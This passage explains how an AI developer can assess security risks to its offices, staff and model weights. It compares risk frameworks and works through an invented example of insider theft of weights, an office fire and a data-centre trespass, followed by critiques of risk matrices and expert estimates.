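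A team can use the MITRE ATLAS catalogue, which draws on real attacks and researchers' demonstrations, to find branches it might otherwise overlook. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) links many of these attacks to security measures from a NIST catalogue. It divides an AI system into its surroundings, software, model and data, because the same measure may need different checks in each.

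Kressel and colleagues also advise developers to classify a whole model as sensitive if it learns from sensitive information, because users may be able to extract what it learned. An entry in ATLAS shows that an attack is possible but includes no estimate of its frequency, so the catalogue is much more useful for identifying threats than for assessing their likelihood.

### What do AI-specific frameworks add?

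NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It covers harm from AI systems to people and society, and qualities such as safety, fairness and privacy, both of which an ordinary security assessment might ignore. It has no scale for rating attackers. A companion document from 2024 lists 12 risks of generative AI, including easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons. That list is more useful for assessing misuse than burglary or bribery.

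NIST is revising its AI Risk Management Framework, but version 1.0 is still the published one. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These cuts would barely affect an assessment of threats from spies or arsonists, but a developer would have to remember to include misinformation when listing ways its model could be misused.

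NIST has also released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which extends its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. KPMG describes the profile as voluntary but expects that regulators might use it to judge whether a company has taken enough care. Kressel and colleagues complained in April 2025 that NIST had published no guidance on securing AI systems. The draft begins to fill that gap, but a developer should check for a newer version before basing its process on it.

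*Adapting Cybersecurity Frameworks to Manage Frontier AI Risks*, from the American think tank IAPS, recommends that developers start with a framework of functions such as the AI RMF, because guides to it already exist, and build detailed catalogues of attackers' methods for later use. This order is questionable for identifying threats. A list of functions can help developers notice that nobody is responsible for measuring risk, but it will not help them find a specific weakness such as a cleaner's pass. ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' methods, is already free to use, so developers have little reason to delay using one.

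Other researchers have tried to bring AI companies closer to established risk management. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) follows much the same sequence as ISO 31000, but adds open-ended testing of models to find unexpected risks and calls for numerical thresholds that trigger action. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares AI companies' own safety frameworks with international standards to recommend what future standards should contain. For now, a developer needs the general methods to assess the risk of attacks on its offices, staff and model weights.

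An AI developer can use several of these processes together, such as ProtectUK's for an attack on the office and NIST's for theft of the model weights. Its assessors then have to convert their results to the chance of a successful attack over the same period before entering them in the risk register.

| Process | Best use | Data needed | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 with ISO/IEC 27005 | A common process for all the company's risks | Objectives, risk criteria and evidence the company chooses | No fixed scales, so two companies' ratings may not be comparable |
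| NPSA | Deciding which assets need protection, including from spies | A full list of assets, and threat information | No set way to calculate risk |
| NIST's risk-assessment guide | Theft and sabotage through computer systems | Judgements about attackers, and known vulnerabilities | Treats bombing like a natural disaster |
| ProtectUK | A first assessment of terrorist attacks on a site | An inspection of the site, and staff knowledge | Leaves out most spying; "likelihood" has two possible meanings |
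| FAIR | Comparing the cost of security with frequent losses | Numbers of attempts, success rates and costs | Few data on rare attacks; can miss harm to outsiders |
| STRIDE, attack trees and ATLAS | Finding scenarios | A diagram of the system, and knowledge of past attacks | Scenarios still need ratings for likelihood and harm |
| NIST's AI RMF | Finding harms that an AI system could cause | Information about the model, its uses and the people it affects | No scale for rating attackers |

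## What does a full assessment look like, with numbers?

The developer in the earlier office example can illustrate a complete assessment, from identifying assets to deciding on security measures. The company's figures are invented, so only the method applies to other developers. The company employs 400 researchers, keeps its newest model's weights in a data centre with a second copy in the city office, and has to settle next year's security budget.

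### From assets to scenarios

Staff from security, research, personnel and finance start with the assets they ranked highest. They ask who might attack each one and what weakness the attacker could use. A real register might hold dozens of scenarios, but this example uses three.

| Asset | Possible attacker | Weakness | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the newest model | A foreign intelligence service | Any of 25 engineers can copy them alone | **A.** An engineer recruited by the service copies the weights |
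| People in the city office | An anti-technology extremist | Rubbish and a broken camera in the loading bay | **B.** The extremist sets fire to the office |
| Data centre | Protesters who want to stop its work | A low fence with no alarm | **C.** Trespassers get in, and the operators shut the site down for a day |

### Where the estimates come from

The team thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the service tries to recruit one of the engineers in the coming year, and a 20 per cent chance that an attempt ends with the weights copied. Multiplying these gives an 8 per cent likelihood of the theft.

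It is easy to leave out the chance that an attack succeeds. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), a guide to fitting cyber security into a company's general risk management, gives an example with a 60 per cent chance that criminals attack a payroll system. It multiplies this by the $2 million that a successful attack would cost and records a risk of $1.2 million, which is right only if every attack succeeds. If three in ten succeeded, the risk would be $360,000. Another example in the guide, about medical records, does include the chance of success.

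The team could not calculate either of its percentages from past thefts, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Even if ten developers had each gone three years without a theft, the yearly chance could still be as high as about 12 per cent, at the 95 per cent level used earlier. RAND's score for bribery does not measure the chance of a complete theft, so the team cannot use it instead. The team therefore records a best guess of 8 per cent, with a range of 1 to 20 per cent and low confidence.

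NIST suggests testing such a range by asking the experts whether they would bet $100 that the true value lies inside it, which may make them more honest about their uncertainty. But nobody can settle a bet about the true chance of a rare theft, so the team will not learn from it who estimates well.

For the loss, the team uses three estimates: $0.5 billion at best, $5.5 billion at worst and $1.5 billion as the most likely. A standard formula gives the most likely figure four times the weight of each of the others:

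*Average loss = (best case + 4 × most likely + worst case) ÷ 6 = $2 billion*

A simple average of the three would be $2.5 billion, so the choice of formula changes the result by half a billion dollars. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars and warns that a theft could erase years of technological advantage. The team counts the lost advantage but leaves out the training cost, because the company still has its model after the theft. The $2 billion also excludes harm to other people, which has its own line in the register.

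The other two estimates are simpler. For the fire, the team uses a probability of 5 per cent, the top of the range estimated earlier for an attack on this office, and a cost of $40 million for repairs, temporary premises and delayed work. For the trespass, there was a shutdown in three of the past five years, according to the company's log, which suggests a 60 per cent chance. At $50,000 an hour, a day without the data centre costs $1.2 million.

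### The same risks on a matrix and in money

The team first scores each scenario on two four-point scales and multiplies the scores, as in the matrices described in the previous section.

| Score | Yearly likelihood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $1m |
| 2 | 1% to 10% | $1m to $10m |
| 3 | 10% to 50% | $10m to $100m |
| 4 | Over 50% | Over $100m |

It then multiplies the likelihood by the loss, as FAIR does, to get an expected yearly loss from theft of $160 million. This is an average over many imaginary years. In most years the company will lose nothing to theft, and in a bad year it will lose about $2 billion.

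| Scenario | Likelihood | Loss | Matrix score | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Theft of the weights | 8% | $2bn | 2 × 4 = 8 | $160m |
| B. Office fire | 5% | $40m | 2 × 3 = 6 | $2m |
| C. Trespass at the data centre | 60% | $1.2m | 4 × 2 = 8 | $0.72m |

The theft and the trespass get the same score on the matrix, although the expected loss from the theft is 222 times larger. The trespass is 7.5 times as likely, so it gets two more points for likelihood. The theft would cost about 1,700 times as much, but it gets only two more points for cost because the top band has no upper limit.

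The fire scores below the trespass even though its expected loss is nearly three times higher. The fire's higher expected loss is less certain than the gap between theft and trespass. It holds only if the likelihood of fire is above 1.8 per cent, and the earlier range for the office went down to 0.1 per cent. The calculation also counts at most one trespass a year. If trespasses happen independently at a steady rate, a 60 per cent chance of at least one means about 0.9 a year on average, which raises the expected loss from trespass to $1.1 million.

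### Why possible deaths need their own scale

The $40 million for the fire does not include deaths. If one fire in ten killed people, and those fires killed three people on average, the expected toll would be 0.3 deaths per fire, or 0.015 a year at the estimated likelihood.

Economists can turn this into money. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, report that analysts often valued a life at $6 million to $7 million, and that a study for the US Department of Homeland Security proposed doubling the figure for deaths from terrorism. Mueller and Stewart prefer to use the ordinary value and add any wider economic and psychological damage separately.

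At $7 million a life, the possible deaths add $2.1 million to the average cost of a fire, bringing the total to $42.1 million. The score for loss stays at 3, and would do so even if the value of a life were doubled. Leaders who saw only this column could not tell that one of the three scenarios might kill their staff.

The team therefore adds a second scale for harm to people, running from minor injuries (1) through serious injuries (2) and one death (3) to several deaths (4). The fire now scores 2 × 4 = 8 for harm to people and the trespass scores 4 × 1 = 4, which reverses their order. The team writes "unknown" for the theft instead of leaving the box blank. ProtectUK suggests that an organisation can also set a separate risk appetite for each type of impact. These leaders might accept a 5 per cent chance of losing $40 million but not a 5 per cent chance of a fire that could kill people,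 at least while there are cheap precautions they have not yet taken.

### Choosing a measure against the theft

ProtectUK's *Stage 3* (2024) gives four options for each risk: avoid it, share it, modify it or retain it. The developer immediately deletes the copy in the office to avoid part of the risk. This barely changes the 8 per cent, because the same engineers can reach the copy in the data centre. The developer could share the risk by buying insurance, but an insurer cannot get the model back, and ProtectUK warns that responsibility stays with the organisation. Retaining the risk would mean accepting an expected loss of $160 million a year.

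The remaining option is to modify the risk, so the team proposes a rule that nobody can reach the weights alone. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* describes how such a rule works. No one has permanent access, and anyone who needs to reach the weights asks a colleague for temporary access and gives a business reason. The paper says even new AI companies without large resources can do this.

For this developer, the rule costs $20 million a year. Software and approvers account for $4 million, and lost research time accounts for the other $16 million. The 400 researchers cost $160 million a year, and the team expects the new procedure to take a tenth of their time.

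In return, the intelligence service would have to recruit two people, or recruit one and deceive the other. The team thinks this would cut the chance that an attempt succeeds from 20 to 7.5 per cent. The yearly likelihood of theft would then fall from 8 to 3 per cent, and the expected loss from $160 million to $60 million. The rule would therefore save $100 million a year on average, or $80 million after its cost, leaving a residual risk of $60 million a year. If the yearly chances stayed the same, the chance of at least one theft in five years would fall from 34 to 14 per cent. Leaders may find it easier to judge whether they can accept a one-in-seven chance of theft over five years than an expected loss of $60 million a year.

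The theft still scores 8 on the matrix, because likelihoods of 3 per cent and 8 per cent fall in the same band. A manager who judged measures by their effect on the score would therefore reject the rule.

The reduction to 7.5 per cent is the estimate most open to challenge. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists two-person approval for access to weights among more than 100 security measures, so at least one large developer considers it practical. But Anthropic designed those measures mainly against skilled non-state attackers, and said it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

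The team costs measures for the other two scenarios as well.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Likelihood before and after | Expected loss saved | Saved per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule for the weights | $20m | 8%, then 3% | $100m | $5 |
| Clearing the loading bay and maintaining its camera | $0.2m | 5%, then 2.5% | $1m | $5 |
| Alarm on the data-centre fence | $0.3m | 60%, then 30% | $0.36m | $1.20 |

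If money ran short, the fence alarm would be the first measure to cut, even though the trespass tied for the highest score on the matrix. On these figures, even a perfect measure against the trespass would be worth at most $0.72 million a year. The loading bay work is easy to justify because it also halves the expected deaths. Cheap measures are often better. Mueller and Stewart cite a study of shopping centres in which reporting suspicious packages cut the risk by 60 per cent, while searching bags at the entrances, which was costly and inconvenient, cut it by only 15 per cent.

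The team also considers limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. This would cost $40 million a year and halve the risk of theft. On its own, the limit would save $80 million, but once the two-person rule is in place it would save only $30 million, so the team rejects it. A developer that compared each measure with the original $160 million would adopt both.

### How wrong can the 8 per cent be?

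The head of finance asks why anyone should spend $20 million because of a guess. The team can answer by working backwards from the cost to the likelihood at which the rule only just pays for itself. The rule removes five of the original eight percentage points, or 62.5 per cent of the risk. If it always removes the same share:

*Break-even likelihood = yearly cost ÷ (share of risk removed × loss) = $20m ÷ (0.625 × $2,000m) = 1.6%*

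The leaders now need to agree only on whether the likelihood is above 1.6 per cent, or about 1 in 60, rather than on the estimate of 8 per cent.

| Original likelihood | Expected loss without the rule | Saved by the rule | Gain or loss after its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20m | $12.5m | −$7.5m |
| 1.6% | $32m | $20m | 0 |
| 4% | $80m | $50m | +$30m |
| 8% | $160m | $100m | +$80m |
| 20% | $400m | $250m | +$230m |

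The rule is worth adopting across most of the team's range of estimates, but not at the bottom. Someone who believes the chance of theft is 1 per cent can reasonably oppose it. However, adopting the rule unnecessarily would waste $7.5 million a year, while rejecting it would give up $80 million if the true chance were 8 per cent.

The answer also depends on the other estimates. If the theft would cost only $500 million, the break-even likelihood rises to 6.4 per cent. If the rule removes only a quarter of the risk, it rises to 4 per cent. At a likelihood of 8 per cent, the rule is still worth buying in either case, but not if both are true, because the break-even likelihood is then 16 per cent. The team should therefore use its remaining time to refine its estimates of the size of the loss and the effect of the rule, as well as the likelihood. For example, it could ask outside specialists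 to try to persuade two engineers to approve a false request.

Government agencies use the same calculation when they cannot estimate how likely an attack is. When the US Transportation Security Administration proposed a rule on aircraft security, it lacked the data to calculate the risk, so it worked out break-even figures for four attack scenarios, according to the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Mueller and Stewart applied the method to the increase in US spending on domestic counter-terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, when annual spending rose by $75 billion. If the extra money halved the risk, it would have had to prevent 150 attacks a year as costly as the Boston Marathon bombing to break even. They considered that number implausible and concluded that the increase was probably too large.

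A break-even figure shows how large a threat would have to be to justify the rule's cost, but somebody still has to judge whether the threat is that large. The figure also treats a small chance of losing $2 billion as no worse than a guaranteed loss of the same expected value. A company that could not survive losing $2 billion has good reason to adopt the rule even if the likelihood is somewhat below 1.6 per cent.

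### The register entry

The leaders approve the two-person rule, and the team records the theft risk in its register. The entry below includes what ProtectUK expects a register to show, plus fields from NIST's template for a detailed record, such as the source of the information and the date of the next check.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference and date | A1, 1 December 2026 |
| Risk | Because 25 engineers can each copy the weights alone, a foreign intelligence service could recruit one of them to do so, costing the company its technical lead and giving the service a model with no safeguards |
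| Asset | Weights of the newest model |
| Threat actor | Foreign intelligence service, OC4 |
| Existing measures | Background checks, access logs; office copy deleted |
| Likelihood before the rule | 8% a year (40% chance of an attempt × 20% chance of success); range 1% to 20% |
| Loss | $2bn; range $0.5bn to $5.5bn |
| Harm to other people | Unknown, possibly severe; not included in the loss |
| Expected yearly loss | $160m |
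| Matrix score | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Source | Workshop with eight staff and two outside specialists; no known past theft to count |
| Confidence | Low |
| Priority | First |
| Treatment and measure | Modify: two-person rule for all access to the weights, in force by 31 January 2027 |
| Yearly cost | $20m |
| Residual risk | 3% a year, $60m expected loss; score still 8 |
| Residual risk accepted by | Chief executive |
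| Owner | Head of research computing |
| Next check | 1 March 2027, then every three months |
| Review triggers | New intelligence about recruitment; a stronger model; an engineer bypasses the rule; estimated likelihood rises above 4% |

The head of research computing owns the risk because that person can decide who has access. NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes the owner, who has authority over the risk and bears the loss, from the risk manager, who may fill in the register. It also warns that many incidents became notorious because junior managers had accepted serious risks without telling senior leaders. The entry therefore names the chief executive beside the residual risk.

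The last trigger comes from the measure the team rejected, the limit on data transfers. With the two-person rule in place, the limit would halve the remaining risk for $40 million a year, so it would pay for itself once the expected loss passed $80 million, at a likelihood of 4 per cent. Writing that figure down in advance makes it harder for anyone to explain away bad news later.

The check on 1 March will test whether the measures worked. ProtectUK's *Stage 5* (2024) separates this kind of review, done soon after treatment, from the regular monitoring that follows. The owner will ask an engineer, working alone, to try to open the weights. If the engineer succeeds, the likelihood is still 8 per cent, regardless of the figure recorded in the register.

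### Updating the entry after a new report

The engineer fails to open the weights. Later in March, a police officer tells the company that a foreign service has asked a recruitment agency for the names of the engineers who run the company's model servers.

The team can use Bayes' rule, the method behind the earlier estimate from the café owner's story. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an old CIA article, traces intelligence analysts' interest in probability to the incomplete evidence they usually have to work with. The rule is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

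*New odds = old odds × (chance of the report if true ÷ chance of the report if false)*

The report is evidence that the service is trying to recruit someone, so the team updates the 40 per cent chance of an attempt, which is odds of 2 to 3. The team thinks it would receive such a report in 30 per cent of years with an attempt and 10 per cent of years without one. In a year without one, the officer might have heard a false rumour. The report is three times as likely if there is an attempt, so the team multiplies the odds by three. The new odds are 6 to 3, or a 67 per cent chance.

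The officer said nothing about whether an attempt would succeed, so the team leaves that chance at 7.5 per cent. The likelihood of theft becomes 67 per cent of 7.5 per cent, which is 5 per cent. If the team had instead multiplied the odds of theft by three, the result would have been 8.5 per cent, which is too high, because the team would also expect such a report in years when the service tries and fails.

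| Field | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt | 40% | 67% |
| Chance of success with the two-person rule | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Likelihood of theft | 3% | 5% |
| Expected yearly loss | $60m | $100m |
| Matrix score | 8 | 8 |
| Source | Workshop | Workshop; police report, March 2027 |
| Confidence | Low | Low |
| Measures | Two-person rule | Two-person rule; limit on data transfers |
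| Residual risk after all measures | 3%, $60m | 2.5%, $50m |

The likelihood has passed the 4 per cent trigger. The limit on data transfers would now save $50 million a year and cost $40 million, so the owner recommends it and the chief executive approves. This decision is closer than the first. If the team had judged the report less than about 1.7 times as likely when the service was trying as when it was not, the likelihood would have stayed below 4 per cent and the limit would still have cost more than it saved.

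One report was unlikely to settle the question, because evidence usually only makes an explanation more or less probable, as Zlotnick observes in *A Theorem for Prediction*. If a year had instead passed with no such warning, the chance that the service had tried would have fallen from 40 to 34 per cent on the same estimates.

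## Are the methods reliable against attackers who adapt?

The two-person rule in the worked example cut the yearly chance of theft from 8 to 3 per cent, but only because the team assumed the foreign service would keep trying to recruit engineers. A real service might look for an easier route. Suppose stealing a password would get it the weights 15 per cent of the time. If the service switched to passwords, the chance of theft would fall only to 6 per cent, and the rule would save $40 million a year instead of $100 million. The rule would still be worth its $20 million cost, but it would not be if stealing a password worked more than 17.5 per cent of the time.

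Risk analysts developed many of their methods for hazards such as floods and reactor faults, which do not adapt to defences. Critics doubt that the same methods work against terrorists and spies. They object to risk matrices, the formula that multiplies the chance of an attack by its effects, and the expert estimates used in both.

### When is a risk matrix worse than chance?

Two risks in the same box of a risk matrix can differ a hundredfold in expected loss if each band covers a tenfold range. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (possibly less than 10 per cent) of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

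A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, the first would get a medium rating and the second a high one, even though the first spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

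The errors become systematic when the most harmful risks are also the least likely. Cox showed this with a four-box matrix and a rule that likelihood falls steadily as harm rises. For example, each risk's likelihood in per cent and its cost in millions of dollars might always add up to 75, with anything above 50 counted as high. The matrix rates a risk medium if it is high on one scale, and low if it is high on neither.

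| Likelihood | Cost | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | $10m | Medium | $6.5m |
| 40% | $35m | Low | $14m |
| 10% | $65m | Medium | $6.5m |

Every risk that this matrix rates low has a larger expected loss than every risk it rates medium. Using it to decide which of two differently rated risks is larger would therefore always give the wrong answer, which is worse than tossing a coin. Security risks often follow a similar pattern, because organisations tend to protect their most valuable assets best.

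Cox also worked out how to colour a matrix so that it at least separates the largest risks from the smallest. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his three conditions. Every red risk must be larger than every green one. A small rise in likelihood and harm must not turn a green risk straight to red. Boxes that contain equally large risks should share a colour, at least at the two extremes. Only one three-colour pattern for a 16-box matrix meets all three conditions. It has seven green boxes, covering the lowest band of likelihood and the lowest band of harm, four red boxes in the corner where likelihood and harm are highest, and five yellow boxes in between.

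ProtectUK's matrix has only three low boxes out of 16, so it fails Cox's test if its lowest bands start at zero. That is not necessarily a fault, because Cox's colouring would give the lowest rating to any catastrophe in the bottom likelihood band, and leaders whose company could not survive the loss might reasonably reject that rating. Inconsistent colours are harder to excuse. A review of oil-industry papers, described by the petroleum-engineering magazine JPT, found them in most of the matrices, with some red boxes holding smaller risks than some yellow ones.

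Supporters of matrices have tested how much this matters in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, examined 12 infections that patients could catch from donated blood in Canada. The more severe infections were much rarer (a correlation of −0.81), which is the pattern Cox expected to cause problems. The matrix still gave higher ratings to the infections with higher calculated risks. But its low category covered a thousandfold range, and it misranked some risks once the researchers added four hypothetical infections. They concluded that a matrix is useful for starting a discussion but should not determine the decision.

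Using matrices only for broad comparisons seems right, although one test on 12 infections cannot show how often they fail in security. A matrix can help managers agree that stolen weights matter more than a stolen laptop, but it can't settle closer comparisons, such as the one between the fire and the trespass that it misranked in the worked example.

### Two sites and one attacker

Replacing the boxes with numbers does not deal with attackers who adapt. Suppose a developer has two sites, each worth 100, and expects one attack. An attack on either site succeeds half the time. If the attacker is equally likely to choose either site, the expected loss is:

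*(50% × 50% × 100) + (50% × 50% × 100) = 50*

The developer then hardens the first site so that attacks on it succeed only 10 per cent of the time. If it leaves the chance of attack at each site unchanged, the formula gives:

*(50% × 10% × 100) + (50% × 50% × 100) = 30*

But an attacker who notices the new defences will go to the second site, where half of attacks still succeed, so the expected loss remains 50. If the developer had instead cut attackers' success rate to 30 per cent at both sites, the expected loss would be 30 whichever one was attacked.

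| Defence | Expected loss if the attacker chooses at random | Expected loss if the attacker chooses the weaker site |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | 50 |
| First site at 10%, second at 50% | 30 | 50 |
| Both sites at 30% | 30 | 30 |

A developer that looked only at the middle column would think the last two plans equally good.

Spreading the money is not always better, because buying defences twice often costs more. Suppose the same budget could bring both sites only to 40 per cent, for an expected loss of 40. Let *s* be the chance that the attacker compares the sites before choosing one. If the developer hardens only the first site:

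*Expected loss = 30 × (1 − s) + 50 × s = 30 + 20s*

This reaches 40 when *s* is one half. On these figures, the developer should concentrate its money if the attacker probably won't compare the sites, such as a passing vandal, and spread it across the sites if the attacker probably will, such as an intelligence service.

### Can threat, vulnerability and consequence be multiplied?

The calculation that gave 30 uses a formula from American counter-terrorism, "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence". Threat means the chance of an attack, vulnerability the chance that it succeeds, and consequence the loss if it does. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that the formula leaves out links between the three quantities, that risks calculated with it cannot properly be added together, and that the results cannot show how best to divide a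 security budget.

A fire door at the developer's office shows why the links matter. Staff leave it unlocked one day in ten, and a thief watching the building comes whenever it is unlocked, and only then. Averaged over all days, the chance of an attempt and the chance that the door is unlocked are both 10 per cent. Multiplying them gives a 1 per cent chance of theft each day, but the true figure is 10 per cent because every attempt succeeds.

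In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, examined six of the Department of Homeland Security's models and processes for Congress. Its report, *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis*, endorsed threat, vulnerability and consequence as a way to organise information, but called multiplying them "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. The committee accepted that an assessor can correct for links like the one at the fire door by estimating the chance of success on the days when the thief comes. The formula has no such simple correction for feedback, in which each side's choices change the other's, as at the two sites.

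The National Research Council found that none of the department's methods, except those for natural disasters, were yet adequate to support decisions, because nobody had tested whether they were valid and reliable. Some results were also stated far too precisely. In an example with made-up data for downtown Chicago, security improvements raised an index from 52.48 to 68.78, and the department's analysts presented this as a "31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". The National Research Council pointed out that if each figure could be wrong by 20 per cent, the true value of the first might be higher than that of the second. The review is 16 years old and can't show how good the department's methods are now, but a developer can easily make the same mistakes.

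### What the attacker knows

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) give an example with two hypothetical types of attack in which even good records mislead the defender.

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
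| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Both elite and ordinary attackers succeed about twice as often with type B. Type A looks more dangerous in the first row only because the elite have nearly always chosen it. A defender who had only that row would strengthen the defences against type A, which could push elite attackers towards type B and raise their success rate. An AI developer could make this mistake with its own incident log if skilled attackers had so far preferred one route and amateurs another.

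Attackers can also learn something after the defender has made an estimate. In another example by Brown and Cox, attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B a 60 per cent chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one of them to 100,000, or the deaths from both to 200,000. Suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and tries A if it would not. Defending only against B, which looks like the obvious choice, then saves 540,000 lives on average, while dividing the defences saves 576,000.

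The assessment may affect which attack terrorists choose. If they learned how a defender had ranked five possible attacks, they might avoid those at the top because they expected strong defences there, and the ranking would then be wrong. A developer therefore needs to protect its risk register, since it would show an intruder which routes the company had decided not to close.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, who supported the formula, called adaptation a major challenge in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (2010) and suggested game theory as a further tool. After Brown and Cox criticised this work, Ezell answered that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that methods illustrated with toy examples would work on real problems. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts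 cannot consider knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim.

Brown and Cox's examples prove that the formula can give bad advice, but they don't show how often it does. Ezell's doubt about toy examples applies more strongly to the models that should replace the formula. A model of two sites fits on one page, but a model of several attackers and dozens of routes into an AI company would need far more information than anybody has.

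The formula is least misleading when the attacker has few alternatives or makes little effort to find them. It works well for laptop thieves, who will probably rob a different company if this one buys lockers. Neighbouring companies then face more theft, but the developer's estimate of its own loss is still sound. The formula is more misleading for a foreign service that wants one particular model, because the service has to find another way into the same company.

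### How accurate are expert judgements?

Every calculation in the worked example began with somebody's estimate. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the largest public study of such estimates by security professionals, suggests that people are usually too sure of themselves. It describes a survey in which 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners made 63,130 judgements. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

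Statements that the officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true only 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. Expressing the estimates in words instead of numbers made no meaningful difference. Ninety-six per cent of the officials would have scored better if they had made every judgement with less certainty. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence.

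Professional intelligence reports have done much better. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) checked 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. In 94 per cent of cases, the analysts correctly judged whether the event was more likely to happen than not. They were slightly underconfident, especially on difficult or important questions. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), found the same pattern in 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely".

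The 2014 results left out about a fifth of the forecasts with numbers, mostly because they were too vague for anyone to say whether they had come true. Counting those as partly right or unknown made the overall score only slightly worse.

The difference between the officials and the Canadian analysts probably has more to do with how they worked than with who they were. The officials quickly answered survey questions, mostly about present facts. The analysts wrote about regions they knew well, consulted colleagues, and had to defend their forecasts to a manager. A developer's risk workshop, in which people from finance and research suggest figures in an afternoon, is closer to the survey. The developer could make it more like the Canadian process by asking for written estimates, having someone challenge them, and checking later which were right.

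Such checks work for frequent events, such as attempted burglaries, but hardly at all for the theft of model weights, because five years without a theft would be unsurprising whether the yearly chance was 1 per cent or 8 per cent. The team also could not use the survey results to correct its 8 per cent estimate, because the officials were judging ordinary statements, about half of which might be true.

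Assessors may also disagree with each other. Vatanpour and colleagues quote the international standard on risk-assessment techniques as warning that with matrices "there tends to be significant variation between raters". Cox adds that two people can give opposite ratings to the same risk, partly because their attitudes to uncertain harm differ. Experts may even disagree about whether a past event happened. In Mandel and Barnes's 2014 study, two specialists separately judged whether 50 forecast events had happened, and agreed on 90 per cent of them.

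A developer can measure agreement by giving two groups the same scenarios and keeping them apart until both have finished. If one group says 2 per cent and the other 20, the leaders will see a disagreement that they would have missed with a single workshop.

### Game theory, red teams and a fixed attacker

Game theory replaces the fixed chance of attack with a model of how the attacker chooses. In the version Cox recommends, the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible set of defences, then picks the defences that leave the smallest loss after that response. For the two equally valuable sites, this means making them equally hard to attack.

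If one site were worth 200 and the other 100, the developer should protect the first more heavily. Suppose attacks on either site succeed 50 per cent of the time, and the developer has enough money to cut the two success rates by a total of 40 percentage points, divided as it likes. The best division lowers the rate to 20 per cent at the more valuable site and 40 per cent at the other. The expected loss from an attack is then 40 at either site, so the attacker gains nothing by switching.

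To use this method, the developer needs to know the attacker's options and goals, and how much the attacker can find out. A thief who wants the weights and an arsonist who wants publicity would value the same two sites differently. Where the developer lacks this knowledge, Brown and Cox suggest listing all the plausible probabilities and choosing the defences whose worst expected loss is smallest. This is safer, but the developer can end up spending money on unlikely attacks because nobody can rule them out. Neither version shows how likely it is that anyone will attack at all.

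In a red-team exercise, specialists play the attacker and try to get in. They adapt as they go, so they may find a combination of weaknesses that nobody in a workshop thought of. The developer has to make sure that they have enough time, skill and freedom to behave like real attackers, and that they do no harm. It also needs a way to use what they find. The National Research Council praised Homeland Security's red teams but wanted a systematic process for getting their ideas into the department's risk models.

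A red team can show that a route works, but not that every route is closed. If a team fails in ten independent attempts, the chance that the next one succeeds could still be as high as about 31 per cent, at the 95 per cent level used earlier. The exercise also does not measure how many real attackers will try.

Nuclear regulators officially describe the attackers that a site's defences have to stop, so they don't need to estimate how often attacks will happen. This description is called a design basis threat. The published American version for power reactors includes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyber attacks. The regulator keeps some details secret, such as the number of attackers. Guards at each plant face a mock assault at least once every three years.

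The description fixes the attackers' resources but leaves them free to choose their route, so strengthening one gate does not help a plant if the attackers can use another. Writing such a description requires good intelligence and the authority to decide which attackers are the site's responsibility. American rules do not require reactor operators to protect against an attack by an enemy state. An AI developer with a data centre near a war would similarly have to decide whether protecting it against drones is the developer's responsibility.

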